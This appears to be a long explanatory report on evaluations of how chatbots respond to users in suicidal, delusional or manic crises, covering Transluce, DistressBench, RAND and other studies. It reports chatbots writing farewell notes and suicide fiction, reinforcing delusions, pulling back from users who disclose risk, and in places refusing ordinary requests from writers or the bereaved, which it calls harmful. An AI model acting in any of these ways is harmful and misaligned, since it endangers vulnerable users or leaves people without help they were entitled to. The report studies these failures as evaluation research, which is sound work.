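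Spring Health paid for the validation study, and everyone who wrote it worked for the company and held equity in it. The six clinicians were also employees and had been through the same training and check-ins, so they may have agreed with one another more than clinicians from different workplaces would. The company benefits if its test becomes a standard, and other companies have begun to use it in their marketing. epachesky, in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, mentions a wellness app called Flourish that has presented its high VERA-MH score as a sign of safety. A co-author of the validation study reported receiving consulting fees from Flourish Science, the company behind the app. Still, Spring Health published the conversations, the clinicians' ratings and the code, so others can check the agreement figures. The study warns against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

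### One judge or a panel

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce judge error. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and two weak judges can outvote a good one.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) tested this on psychosis. They took 16 case descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations from the clinical literature, had Claude rewrite them as first-person messages, and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies (448 judgments). They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled their differences by discussion.

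Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge, scored 0.75 for agreement with the resulting human answers, while Qwen scored 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The majority vote of all three scored 0.74, slightly below Gemini but above the other two, so a panel is a sensible choice when nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

The panel's agreement with the humans varied widely by question. It was almost perfect, at 0.97, on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. Embellishment is harder to score because it is a matter of degree, while a suggestion to see a professional is either present or absent. Most replies are less blatant than one from Llama. A user wrote of having magical powers and being hunted by forces that looked like green shadows, and Llama suggested a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on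 the nature of those powers.

For Transluce's study, this suggests that the rates for connecting users with human support are probably more accurate than the rates for reinforcing delusions, which depend on the harder kind of judgment. But the evidence is thin. Each question's score is based on only 64 replies, so a few disputed ones can change it considerably. Each reply was also to a single message, whereas Transluce's judges read whole conversations. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so some of the disagreement may have been their error.

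### The objection that AI is grading AI

The therapist epachesky, writing before Transluce published its study, complained that tests such as VERA-MH, SIM-VAIL and MindEval amount to "AI talking to AI, then evaluated by AI". By epachesky's count, ten clinicians had checked the judges across all three tests, standing in for an entire profession on a question that affects millions of people. SIM-VAIL later added its review by 27 doctors, but the number of clinicians is still small.

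The worry is reasonable because AI models learn from much of the same text and can miss the same problems. If the simulated user, the chatbot and the judge all treat a certain kind of soothing reply as normal, none of them will flag it. Using a judge from a different company than the chatbot's helps only a little.

Human labels are the main check on the judge, because they let people outside the loop measure how often it is wrong. In VERA-MH, the judges disagreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians disagreed with one another. Transluce also released its transcripts and rubrics, so a skeptical clinician can read the conversations and score them again.

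This answer is less convincing when the clinicians themselves disagree. epachesky was troubled that the most common disagreement between pairs of clinicians in the VERA-MH study, 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes of the scale. This is partly because the rubric gives the lowest rating for a single serious failure, so two clinicians who disagreed only about whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicide could choose opposite ratings. Transluce scores each behavior separately, which should reduce this problem because a disagreement about one behavior doesn't affect the scores for the others.

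Experts can also disagree about whether a behavior is harmful. Reese and colleagues, who consulted five psychologists and psychiatrists, mark a chatbot down for challenging or questioning a delusion at all, because the user may respond by looking for reasons to keep believing it. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to the user who feared that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, the chatbot says plainly that no aircraft can do that, so the reply would fail one of the seven questions. Even if a judge applied either rubric perfectly, its agreement with human labelers would not show which rubric is better for the patient.

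## Endorsing suicide and directing people to human help

Transluce found almost no conversations in which a newer model endorsed or facilitated suicide. Newer models also directed users to human support significantly more often than models from GPT-4o's generation did. The Chinese models were less likely than the others to direct users to real people, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

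A chatbot endorses suicide if it says or implies to someone that ending their life would be right or reasonable. It facilitates suicide if it makes the act easier, for example by helping with a plan. Merely discussing suicide does neither. *Basic facts + statistics*, by the nonprofit TWLOHA, explains that asking people whether they are thinking about suicide doesn't give them the idea and lets them answer honestly. A chatbot can also give information about suicide, such as national rates, without encouraging anyone, although some information is dangerous for some people to have.

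A chatbot can also miss signs that a user is in danger. For example, a user might write that their family would be better off without them, then ask for help cutting the household bills. A judge checking for endorsement of suicide would flag a reply that agreed about the family, but not one that missed the warning and only listed bills to cut. A model could therefore never endorse suicide and still be useless to someone in danger, so the rate at which it connects users with human support matters too.

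### How much "almost none" can establish

If a model endorses suicide in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The study averaged about 650 conversations per variant. Zero cases in that many conversations would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 0.5%. "Almost none" also allows for a few cases. One case would raise the bound to about 0.7%, and three would raise it to about 1.2%.

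These bounds are too optimistic because repeat conversations with the same persona are not independent. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI, provides an extreme example. It ran 718 scripted crisis conversations three times each with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the final reply was blank in 162 of the 2,154 runs. If the blanks had been random, probably no conversation would have had one in all three runs, but 46 did. The blanks seem to have come from a filter that reacted the same way every time. A model's own mistakes vary more from run to run, but they can cluster too.

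In the worst case, the effective sample is only 157 and the upper bound is about 1.9%. The bound is higher for suicidal users alone, since some of the 157 personas had psychosis or mania instead. Combining the results of several newer models helps less than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same personas. Repeating the tests would not reveal a weakness that none of these personas triggers.

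Even a very low failure rate could affect many people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. At the company's earlier estimate of 0.15%, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A failure rate of 0.5% among that group would affect 7,500 people a week, and a rate of 0.01% would affect 150. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of harm, but they show how little a test of this size can rule out. Showing that the rate is below one in 1.5 million would take about 4.5 million independent conversations with no failures.

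The conversations in which Transluce found almost no endorsement were also fairly short, averaging about 20 messages. Rein and colleagues published 20 much longer ones, of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave. They succeeded in 18. Most often, in 15 conversations, the model went along with the user instead of intervening, and in at least one it romanticized or justified suicide or self-harm. These results show that a 2026 model can still fail in these ways, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, since the testers were trying to cause failures and worked with only one model.

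### The RAND study of 2024 models

An earlier study from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, measured how chatbots answered direct questions about suicide. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered directly or deflected. They did this in October 2024 through cloud services for developers, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

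Stamatis and colleagues later put the same questions to three versions of GPT-5. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Model | High-risk questions | Very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 0.2% |

All three 2024 models refused every question in the most dangerous group, which included requests for instructions. They were much less consistent on the next most dangerous group. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. Yet ChatGPT often deflected when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini answered only 25% of the safest questions, such as those about statistics. When ChatGPT did refer people to a hotline, it gave an outdated number instead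 of 988.

OpenAI's models did not improve steadily on this test. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions directly about as often as GPT-4o mini had, and far more often than GPT-5. But these comparisons are fragile because only five of the 30 questions were high-risk and six very high-risk. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers to very high-risk questions came from one question, which it answered 81% of the time. Asking a question 100 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how it would answer others.

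Answering a question about suicide directly is also different from endorsing suicide. RAND asked its questions without any surrounding conversation, so nothing indicated whether the person asking was a student, a worried parent or someone in danger. Transluce's simulated users were all in crisis. A model could give more information than before when asked a question without context and still have become better at responding to someone who is visibly suicidal.

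Older models were also poor at judging how much danger a person was in. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of veterans in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the risk lower than mental health professionals did in the most acute cases and higher in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so a test that only counted referrals would have given it a perfect score.

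Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns. The models still generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

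### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Both companies reported large improvements in late 2025. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often than before. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

The 65% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rate it started from. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many people with a bad reply. OpenAI had introduced other safeguards alongside the retrained model, so the model may not account for the whole reduction. Neither figure measures how often the model endorsed suicide, since a reply can fall short of OpenAI's standards in milder ways.

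Anthropic published how often its models responded appropriately on three tests. The first used single messages that showed clear risk. The second used conversations with several exchanges and checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the third, a newer Claude model continued real conversations that users had shared as feedback, many of which an older model had handled badly.

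| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several exchanges | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an earlier conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 already passed the single-message test 97% of the time, but it responded appropriately in barely half of the longer conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have missed both the problem and most of the later progress. Anthropic describes the third test as harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Opus 4.5 still did better on it than on the second test, possibly because the cases were easier.

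These results, like Transluce's, show an improvement, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes from one organization's rubric. But the two companies' scores are not comparable, because each company used its own definition of a good reply.

### DistressBench and the missing steps

DistressBench, published in October 2026, scores models against a written standard of good crisis support. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of all 718 conversations. An AI model drafted a checklist for each conversation, averaging almost ten items, and a clinician heavily revised it. The items cover seven areas, including recognizing the crisis, calming the situation and directing the user to suitable help. Three AI judges decide by majority vote whether the model's final reply satisfies each item, and more important items count for more.

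The median model of the 25 satisfied 71.4% of the weighted checklist, while replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%. Unlike the models, the clinicians could see the checklist, so their score shows that the standard is achievable but not that they would normally do that well. The models were much better at avoiding mistakes than at taking useful steps. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on not moralizing, but only 70.3% of those on resources and 46.0% of those on de-escalation.

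In the study's best-known result, models satisfied every item on recognizing a crisis in 36,337 conversations but missed at least one resource item in 12,824 of those (35.3%). The share ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. A model that missed an item may still have referred the user to help, because the item might be the specific crisis service or safety step that a clinician wanted for that situation. TIME introduced its report on the study, Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026), by saying that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which is easy to misread as meaning that they refer people nowhere.

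Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed resource item to find out what was missing. In 94.5% of them, the model encouraged the user to contact some source of human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% contained no route to human help. Applying that rate to the 35.3% implies that models offered no human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognized a crisis, assuming that replies with no missed resource item did offer some.

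Scoring only the final reply makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the model had suggested human help earlier but did not repeat the suggestion at the end. A person who has just read a crisis-line number may not need it again two messages later. But in 8% of the sample, the model offered no help adequate to the risk the user had expressed. Models also did little better when the danger was more urgent, scoring 70.0% with users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% with those who were acting on those plans.

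Models seem able to recognize what most of the missed items required. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies next to better-scoring ones. The models could usually pick the reply that satisfied the checklist when told what it required, but they usually chose their own when simply asked which was better. In 39.4% of their explanations about resource items, they argued that the omission was right. That may be true in some cases, because the study provides only weak evidence that clinicians prefer higher-scoring replies.

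The ranking of models deserves more caution than the overall pattern. Meta's models took the top three places, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A different panel of judges produced almost the same ranking, but adjusting for reply length changed it more. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and fell to seventh after the adjustment. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. The rate of missed resource items hardly changed with length, so short replies do not explain the omissions.

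### Whether DistressBench contradicts Transluce

The two studies are compatible because Transluce reports a change between generations, while DistressBench reports how far current models are from a standard. If older models suggested human help in half of crises and newer ones did so in nearly all, that would be a large improvement, even if a third of the newer models' replies still left out a step that a clinician wanted. The findings look even closer on Transluce's broader question of whether the model connected the user with human support at all, because current models in DistressBench do so in the great majority of crises they recognize.

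Another 2026 study, which Rein and colleagues cite, provides independent evidence that the remaining shortfall is real. Bentley and colleagues applied the VERA-MH test to ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. That test also has a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean that the models never suggested help.

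DistressBench cannot confirm Transluce's trend because it did not include GPT-4o, Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5. One of its older models, Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, came last and satisfied only 20.2% of the recognition items. That fits the trend, but it is a single model. Newer versions also did not always do better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% overall and Fable 5 scored 69.4%, mainly because Fable 5.1 returned fewer blank replies. In the 668 conversations that both answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%.

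Fable 5's blank responses also didn't correspond well to how much danger the user was in. They occurred in 34.2% of runs in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of runs about planning suicide. A test that checked only for harmful text would have counted every blank response as safe, even though the user received no help.

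## Indirect requests: fiction, role-play and farewell notes

In an indirect request, the user asks for help with an ordinary task, such as writing a short story, acting out a scene or wording a letter, but something in the request or the earlier conversation suggests that it may be about their own suicide. Newer models almost never endorse suicide outright, but they often go along with these requests.

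In creative writing requests, the model writes a story or poem about a suicide, and the main character may share the user's job, family and troubles. In role-play, the user and the model act out the death or its aftermath, with the model speaking as another character, such as a relative. Unlike a story, a role-play can continue for as long as the user keeps typing. Practical preparation covers tasks that would be useful if the user died. The usual example is a farewell note, but the posthumous social media posts in the Habib lawsuit would also belong here.

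Transluce calls creative writing about the user's own suicide a gray-area behavior and describes role-play about suicide as similarly less clear-cut. It classes help with a farewell note as "instrumental support for death preparation". The distinction makes sense because people write stories about suicide for many reasons, some healthy, whereas clinicians treat a suicidal person's farewell note to real relatives as a sign that the person may be moving from thinking about suicide to preparing for it.

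### How often models help

Transluce found that recent models still help with creative writing even when details suggest that it may be about the user's own suicide. It found much less help with farewell notes, reporting "few remaining instances" of support for death preparation among these models. Axios summarized the results more harshly, saying that most models were too willing to help with fiction, farewell notes and other tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

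The two accounts are compatible if most models help with a note occasionally and few do so often. But someone who read only the Axios report could easily conclude that models write farewell notes as readily as they write fiction, and Transluce's wording suggests otherwise. Its announcement gives percentages for delusion reinforcement but not for either of these findings. It refers readers to the table in its interactive report for the rates of individual models.

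Chatbots' help with farewell notes was a known problem before the study. According to an Associated Press story published by PBS, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for fictional teenagers in 2025, and the chatbot wrote poems about self-harm and suicide notes for them. Another AP story from that year, carried by This Is Tucson, describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT offered to draft a teenager's suicide letter. Neither story shows how common such replies were.

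### Why models treat a crisis as a task

Transluce attributes many of the remaining failures to models treating the user's situation as a practical task to help with. A model asked for a letter can satisfy the request by writing a good one, and may never consider whether the letter should be written at all.

Training chatbots to be helpful probably makes the problem worse. Schlosser, interviewed for Axios' report on Mpathic's clinician-designed test, says that a model trying to be helpful "usually wants to agree with the user". An assistant that agrees and helps efficiently is dangerous when the user's goal is to leave everything in order before dying.

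Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, partly blames poor detection. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," she told Axios. This could describe two failures that need different remedies. If the model doesn't detect that the story is about the user, it needs to get better at reading the conversation. But better detection will change little if the model already detects this and writes the story anyway. In that case, the developer has to train it how to respond.

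Schwettmann also said that while she was working on the study, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A story that includes real friends and their likely grief resembles a rehearsal more than a novel. This is a single anecdote, and Axios does not say which version of Claude was involved or whether it also urged the friend to get help.

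### Replies that help and harm at once

In many replies to these requests, newer models give the kind of mixed response Axios described. They express concern, suggest a crisis line or a trusted person, and then supply the story or note. Older models more often supplied it with no safety response.

The newer reply is better because it suggests calling someone, and a user who had not thought of that might do it. Even a user who ignores the suggestion learns that the chatbot detected something wrong, and may then find it easier to say more.

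Mixed replies could have become more common without models becoming more willing to write the material. As an invented example, suppose a model writes the requested story in 60% of conversations and, independently, suggests human help in 30%. About 18% of its conversations will contain both. If a newer version writes the story just as often but suggests help in 90% of conversations, the share rises to 54%. A rise in mixed replies can therefore reflect an improvement, even though the replies themselves are still flawed.

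A crisis-line number does not undo the effect of the rest of the reply. The number helps only if the user calls it, but the user has the finished note either way. The reply also sends conflicting messages, because a chatbot that says it is worried and then polishes the goodbye letter is treating the plan as something it can help with. After several such replies, the user may learn to skip the opening paragraph that expresses concern and gives the number.

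A model that gives a mixed reply may have understood the danger and helped anyway, or it may have learned to add a crisis line whenever the word "suicide" appears, without working out whom the story is about. One way to find out would be to give it the same request from someone who is plainly well. If that reply also includes a crisis line, the line is little evidence of what the model understood.

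### A novelist, a mourner and a user at risk

A novelist might ask a chatbot for help with a chapter in which a character dies by suicide. If the conversation is about plot, pacing and the character's sister, and nothing suggests that the writer is in distress, the chatbot should help but leave out any detail about methods that could endanger a reader. Refusing would protect nobody and would treat a long-standing literary subject as forbidden.

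Transluce's test cannot show how models treat writers who are not in crisis, because all its simulated users were in crisis. A model that refused every request for a story about suicide would get a perfect score for avoiding the gray-area behavior, but it would be no help to novelists writing about the subject. Ryan McBain, who led the RAND study of direct questions about suicide, told 404 Media that companies should adopt tests designed with clinicians that cover the whole range from low to very high risk. For fiction, that would mean including writers who are well and counting refusals to help them as failures.

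Suppose a woman whose brother died by suicide wants help with a letter to him, to read at his memorial. A program that looked for sadness, suicide and farewells would find all three in her request, but she is saying goodbye to her brother, and writing the letter may help her grieve. Refusing to help would be cruel. The chatbot still has a reason to ask how she is doing while it helps with the letter, because people bereaved by suicide are at higher risk of suicide themselves.

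The third user says over several messages that he feels like a burden, has stopped seeing friends and is giving away things he used to care about. He then asks for a short story about a man of his age, with his job and two children, whose family finds peace after he dies. The novelist could have made the same request, but after this user's earlier messages, it looks like he is asking the chatbot to confirm that his children would be better off without him.

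A good reply to him would respond to what he has said instead of writing the story. It could point out that the man in the story sounds a lot like him, ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide, and help him reach someone. If he is a writer using his own life as material, the question will have taken a few seconds of his time. Many real conversations will fall somewhere between his and the novelist's, with one or two weak warning signs that could mean nothing.

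### The argument for declining

The argument for declining the third user's request depends on three claims: that a model can detect the signs of danger, that the requested text would add to the danger, and that declining would reduce it. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

*Whether models can detect the signs*

Transluce wrote its simulated users so that their conversations contained evidence of distress, and according to Axios' summary, the distress should have been apparent. That judgment is easier to make for someone who knows the persona. The model had only the messages, and it must also serve many people who write sad stories for ordinary reasons.

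Other tests confirm that models have difficulty with this. In a study in JMIR Mental Health, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic responses and often misjudged the user's context. Formulaic responses are a particular problem with indirect requests, because the novelist and the man with two children need different replies to the same words.

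But developers can improve detection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier signs of distress change the meaning of an ordinary request. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%, though OpenAI again published no starting rate. OpenAI designed the tests itself, using deliberately difficult cases.

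The signs may also be in an earlier conversation, as when a user describes their despair on Monday and asks for the story in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations.

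Safety summaries can be wrong, which could hurt the novelist or the grieving sister. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that confused a character's despair with the author's could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as a warning sign days later. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. But few everyday chats involve fiction about suicide, so this is weak evidence that people writing such fiction will notice no difference.

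*Whether the text adds to the danger*

The case against complying is strongest for farewell notes. Writing to one's children is hard, and a person who is unsure about dying may stop partway through. A chatbot that produces a finished letter in seconds removes that chance. The user can also use the letter immediately, and the only practical objection to this argument is that they could have written it themselves.

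The risk from fiction is less certain. A story in which death brings peace to everyone could make suicide seem like a solution, and repeated role-play could make it feel familiar. But putting suicidal thoughts into a character may also give someone relief or a way to raise the subject. Transluce's "gray area" label reflects this uncertainty. Its experiment could not resolve it because the users were simulated, so there was no way to observe how a story affects a person's life outside the conversation.

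The story's content also matters, because a story in which the character calls a friend and lives is very different from one in which the character dies and the family is grateful. A model could agree to write about despair but decline to write the ending the user asked for. A judge that records only whether the model wrote fiction about suicide would count both stories the same.

*Whether declining reduces the danger*

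If a chatbot declines to write a farewell note, the user may reconsider, write it alone or try another chatbot. Worse, they may feel rejected and stop talking. Dr. Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the RAND study, told the AP that cautious lawyers might want a chatbot to refuse anything containing the word "suicide", and added, "that's not what we want" (This Is Tucson). He believes that far more Americans now turn to chatbots for guidance than to mental health specialists. If he is right, a blanket refusal would harm many people.

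The best evidence about withdrawal comes from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), in which 43 US therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven known risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a stay in a psychiatric hospital, one per message and in a different random order for each client. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words and then marked whether the reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out, gave a specific resource, and invited them to keep talking.

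The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But only 14% of its 829 replies invited the client to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% for a first disclosure and 0.8% for a seventh. The model named a specific resource in 41% of its replies.

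Meanwhile, the model became better at acknowledging the risk. If a client's first disclosure was of past suicidal thoughts, the model had an estimated 27% chance of naming the danger. The odds rose by 62% about every two turns, which would bring the chance to roughly 61% by the seventh. Because the model also invited conversation less often over time, better detection alone might make a chatbot withdraw from more of the people who need it.

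Judd and colleagues argue that this goes against good clinical practice. They cite research showing that asking about suicide in a clinical setting may reduce suicidal thoughts, and a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. People often turn to chatbots because they expect no stigma. If the chatbot becomes distant after they disclose something painful, they may feel abandoned and be less willing to tell anyone else.

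The study's design leaves the cause of the withdrawal uncertain. Every message added one more risk factor, so the length of the conversation and the disclosed risk always rose together. The model might have invited less discussion in any long conversation, whatever the topic. A comparison with equally long conversations about something harmless would have settled this.

The results also cover only one model, which performed about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic tests, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures. Only the therapist who wrote each message judged the reply to it. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary from the institution that employs most of the researchers, acknowledges that the study did not measure effects on real users. The claim that withdrawal feels like rejection is therefore a reasonable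 inference from clinical experience that the experiment did not observe directly.

Sophie Rottenberg's death, which NPR reported, shows why the question is hard. No one can know whether ChatGPT's withdrawal would have left her with nobody to tell or led her to tell the people she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from.

*Declining without withdrawing*

The evidence on withdrawal is a much stronger objection to ending or avoiding the conversation than to declining one piece of writing, since none of the fictional clients in Judd's study asked the chatbot to write anything. A model can refuse to write the note and still ask the user to keep talking. IBTimes UK describes a test in which GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter based on a character's delusions and proposed a different message that acknowledged how intense and overwhelming his thoughts had felt and said that he could not carry the weight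 alone. The character still had a letter he could send, which might have brought him help.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way a model declines. Let *p* be the probability that the user is at risk, *H* the harm that declining would prevent if they are, and *C* the cost of declining if they are not. Declining is better on average when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, so *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

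The model should decline once the probability of harm passes about 2% if the harm is 50 times as bad as an unwelcome refusal, or 20% if it is four times as bad. This is why a farewell note justifies more caution than a short story.

But *H* must also account for any harm the refusal does to the person at risk. A curt refusal that drives them away could make *H* zero or negative, and then declining would be wrong even if the model were certain of the danger. A warm refusal that keeps them talking makes *H* larger. Asking a question first is often better than either, because it barely inconveniences the novelist and the answer can change *p* substantially.

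The argument for declining to help with a farewell note seems sound as long as the model stays in the conversation. The argument is weaker for fiction, because the harm is unproven and the signs of crisis are often faint. In those cases, asking the user directly and changing the story may do more good than refusing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In October 2025 OpenAI added the aim of paying closer attention to indirect signals of suicide or self-harm risk. The version that replaced that one a year later groups its guidance under five values, of which harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent matter most for indirect requests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions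 don't address.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has a section called "consider context carefully", about how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Under that section, the model would be expected to read the request from the man with two children in light of his earlier messages. Harm minimization, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, would then weigh against writing the story as he asked.

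The values can also conflict. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as helping people pursue what matters to them, and the man may say that the story matters deeply to him. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He was writing about the whole document, but indirect requests are a good example of such cases because their wording alone rarely determines the answer.

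OpenAI's May 2026 post is more specific, saying that ChatGPT should refuse a request, de-escalate and guide the user toward support when the context reveals potential harmful intent. More broadly, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest where it can do so safely. By that standard, a reply that supplies both a crisis line and a farewell note fails, because the note is the unsafe part. The rule is harder to apply to a story, which might be unsafe because of its ending or its resemblance to the user, or might not be unsafe.

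In response to Transluce, Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards include training informed by experts and classifiers that "surface support in real time". In its own tests of longer conversations, Anthropic also rewarded Claude for asking clarifying questions. Offering support and asking questions both fit the reply that the man with two children needs, but they leave open whether Claude should then write his story. A classifier that displays support while Claude goes on writing would produce the kind of mixed reply that Transluce found.

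OpenAI's post also goes further than Anthropic's statement by saying that the model should refuse in some of these cases. But Transluce tested models released as late as July 2026, two months after OpenAI's post, and still found recent models that would write about what might be the user's own suicide.

For users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, OpenAI tells the model to take extra care with suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexualized role-play, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of these rules. Protections that rely on a stated age miss teenagers who lie about it, and ChatGPT did not verify ages when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested it in 2025 (PBS).

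## Reinforcing delusions and mania

Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. This improvement is large but less complete than the one on suicide, which newer models almost never endorse.

### What counts as reinforcement

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the license plates on her street have started spelling out messages, and that her neighbors know she has noticed. A reply that reinforces the delusion might be, "Write down each plate and the time you saw it. After a few days, we can work out the code." One that doesn't might be, "That sounds frightening, and I'm glad you told me. I don't think the plates are messages to you. How have you been sleeping, and could someone stay with you tonight?"

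The second reply takes her fear seriously without accepting her explanation for it. Clinicians call this non-collusive empathy, according to *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026). It means acknowledging how the experience feels without agreeing with the belief, and steering the person toward coping, safety and professional support. A reply can tell her that her fear sounds awful without reinforcing the delusion, but telling her she is right to fear the neighbors would reinforce it.

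A neutral reply, such as "I can't tell what the plates mean," neither affirms nor questions the belief. It does not reinforce the delusion, but it does little to help her. Neutrality is also hard to keep up. If she next asks the chatbot to sort the plates by first letter, sorting them without comment would imply that the code is worth solving.

A model can reinforce a delusion when it treats a conversation as fiction but the user has never said it is. If she had said she was writing a thriller about a woman who finds a code in license plates, helping with the plot would not reinforce a delusion, because she would not hold the belief herself.

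Mania often shows more in a person's plans than in their beliefs. A chatbot that told the sleepless warehouse supervisor to trust his new energy and resign today would reinforce mania even if it never mentioned his theory about bank loans. Transluce's percentages cover delusions and mania together, and other recent studies have focused on delusions, so much less is known about how models respond to mania.

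### How models and developers compare

On Transluce's test, the newest models differ from one another about as much as they differ from the older ones. The best and worst of the newest models are 34 percentage points apart, and the worst of them is 33 points from the best of the three older models. The spread among the newest models is too wide to be sampling error, so a person with delusions could have a very different experience depending on which one they use. The three older models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the problem was never limited to ChatGPT, although the best-known lawsuits concern it.

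*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement using real conversations. The study took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm from using chatbots, and had newer models answer their messages. An automated judge checked the replies for 16 behaviors. The table shows how often replies contained behaviors in the "delusional" group, such as endorsing a delusion.

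| Model | Replies with delusional behavior |
|---|---|
| Original replies (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
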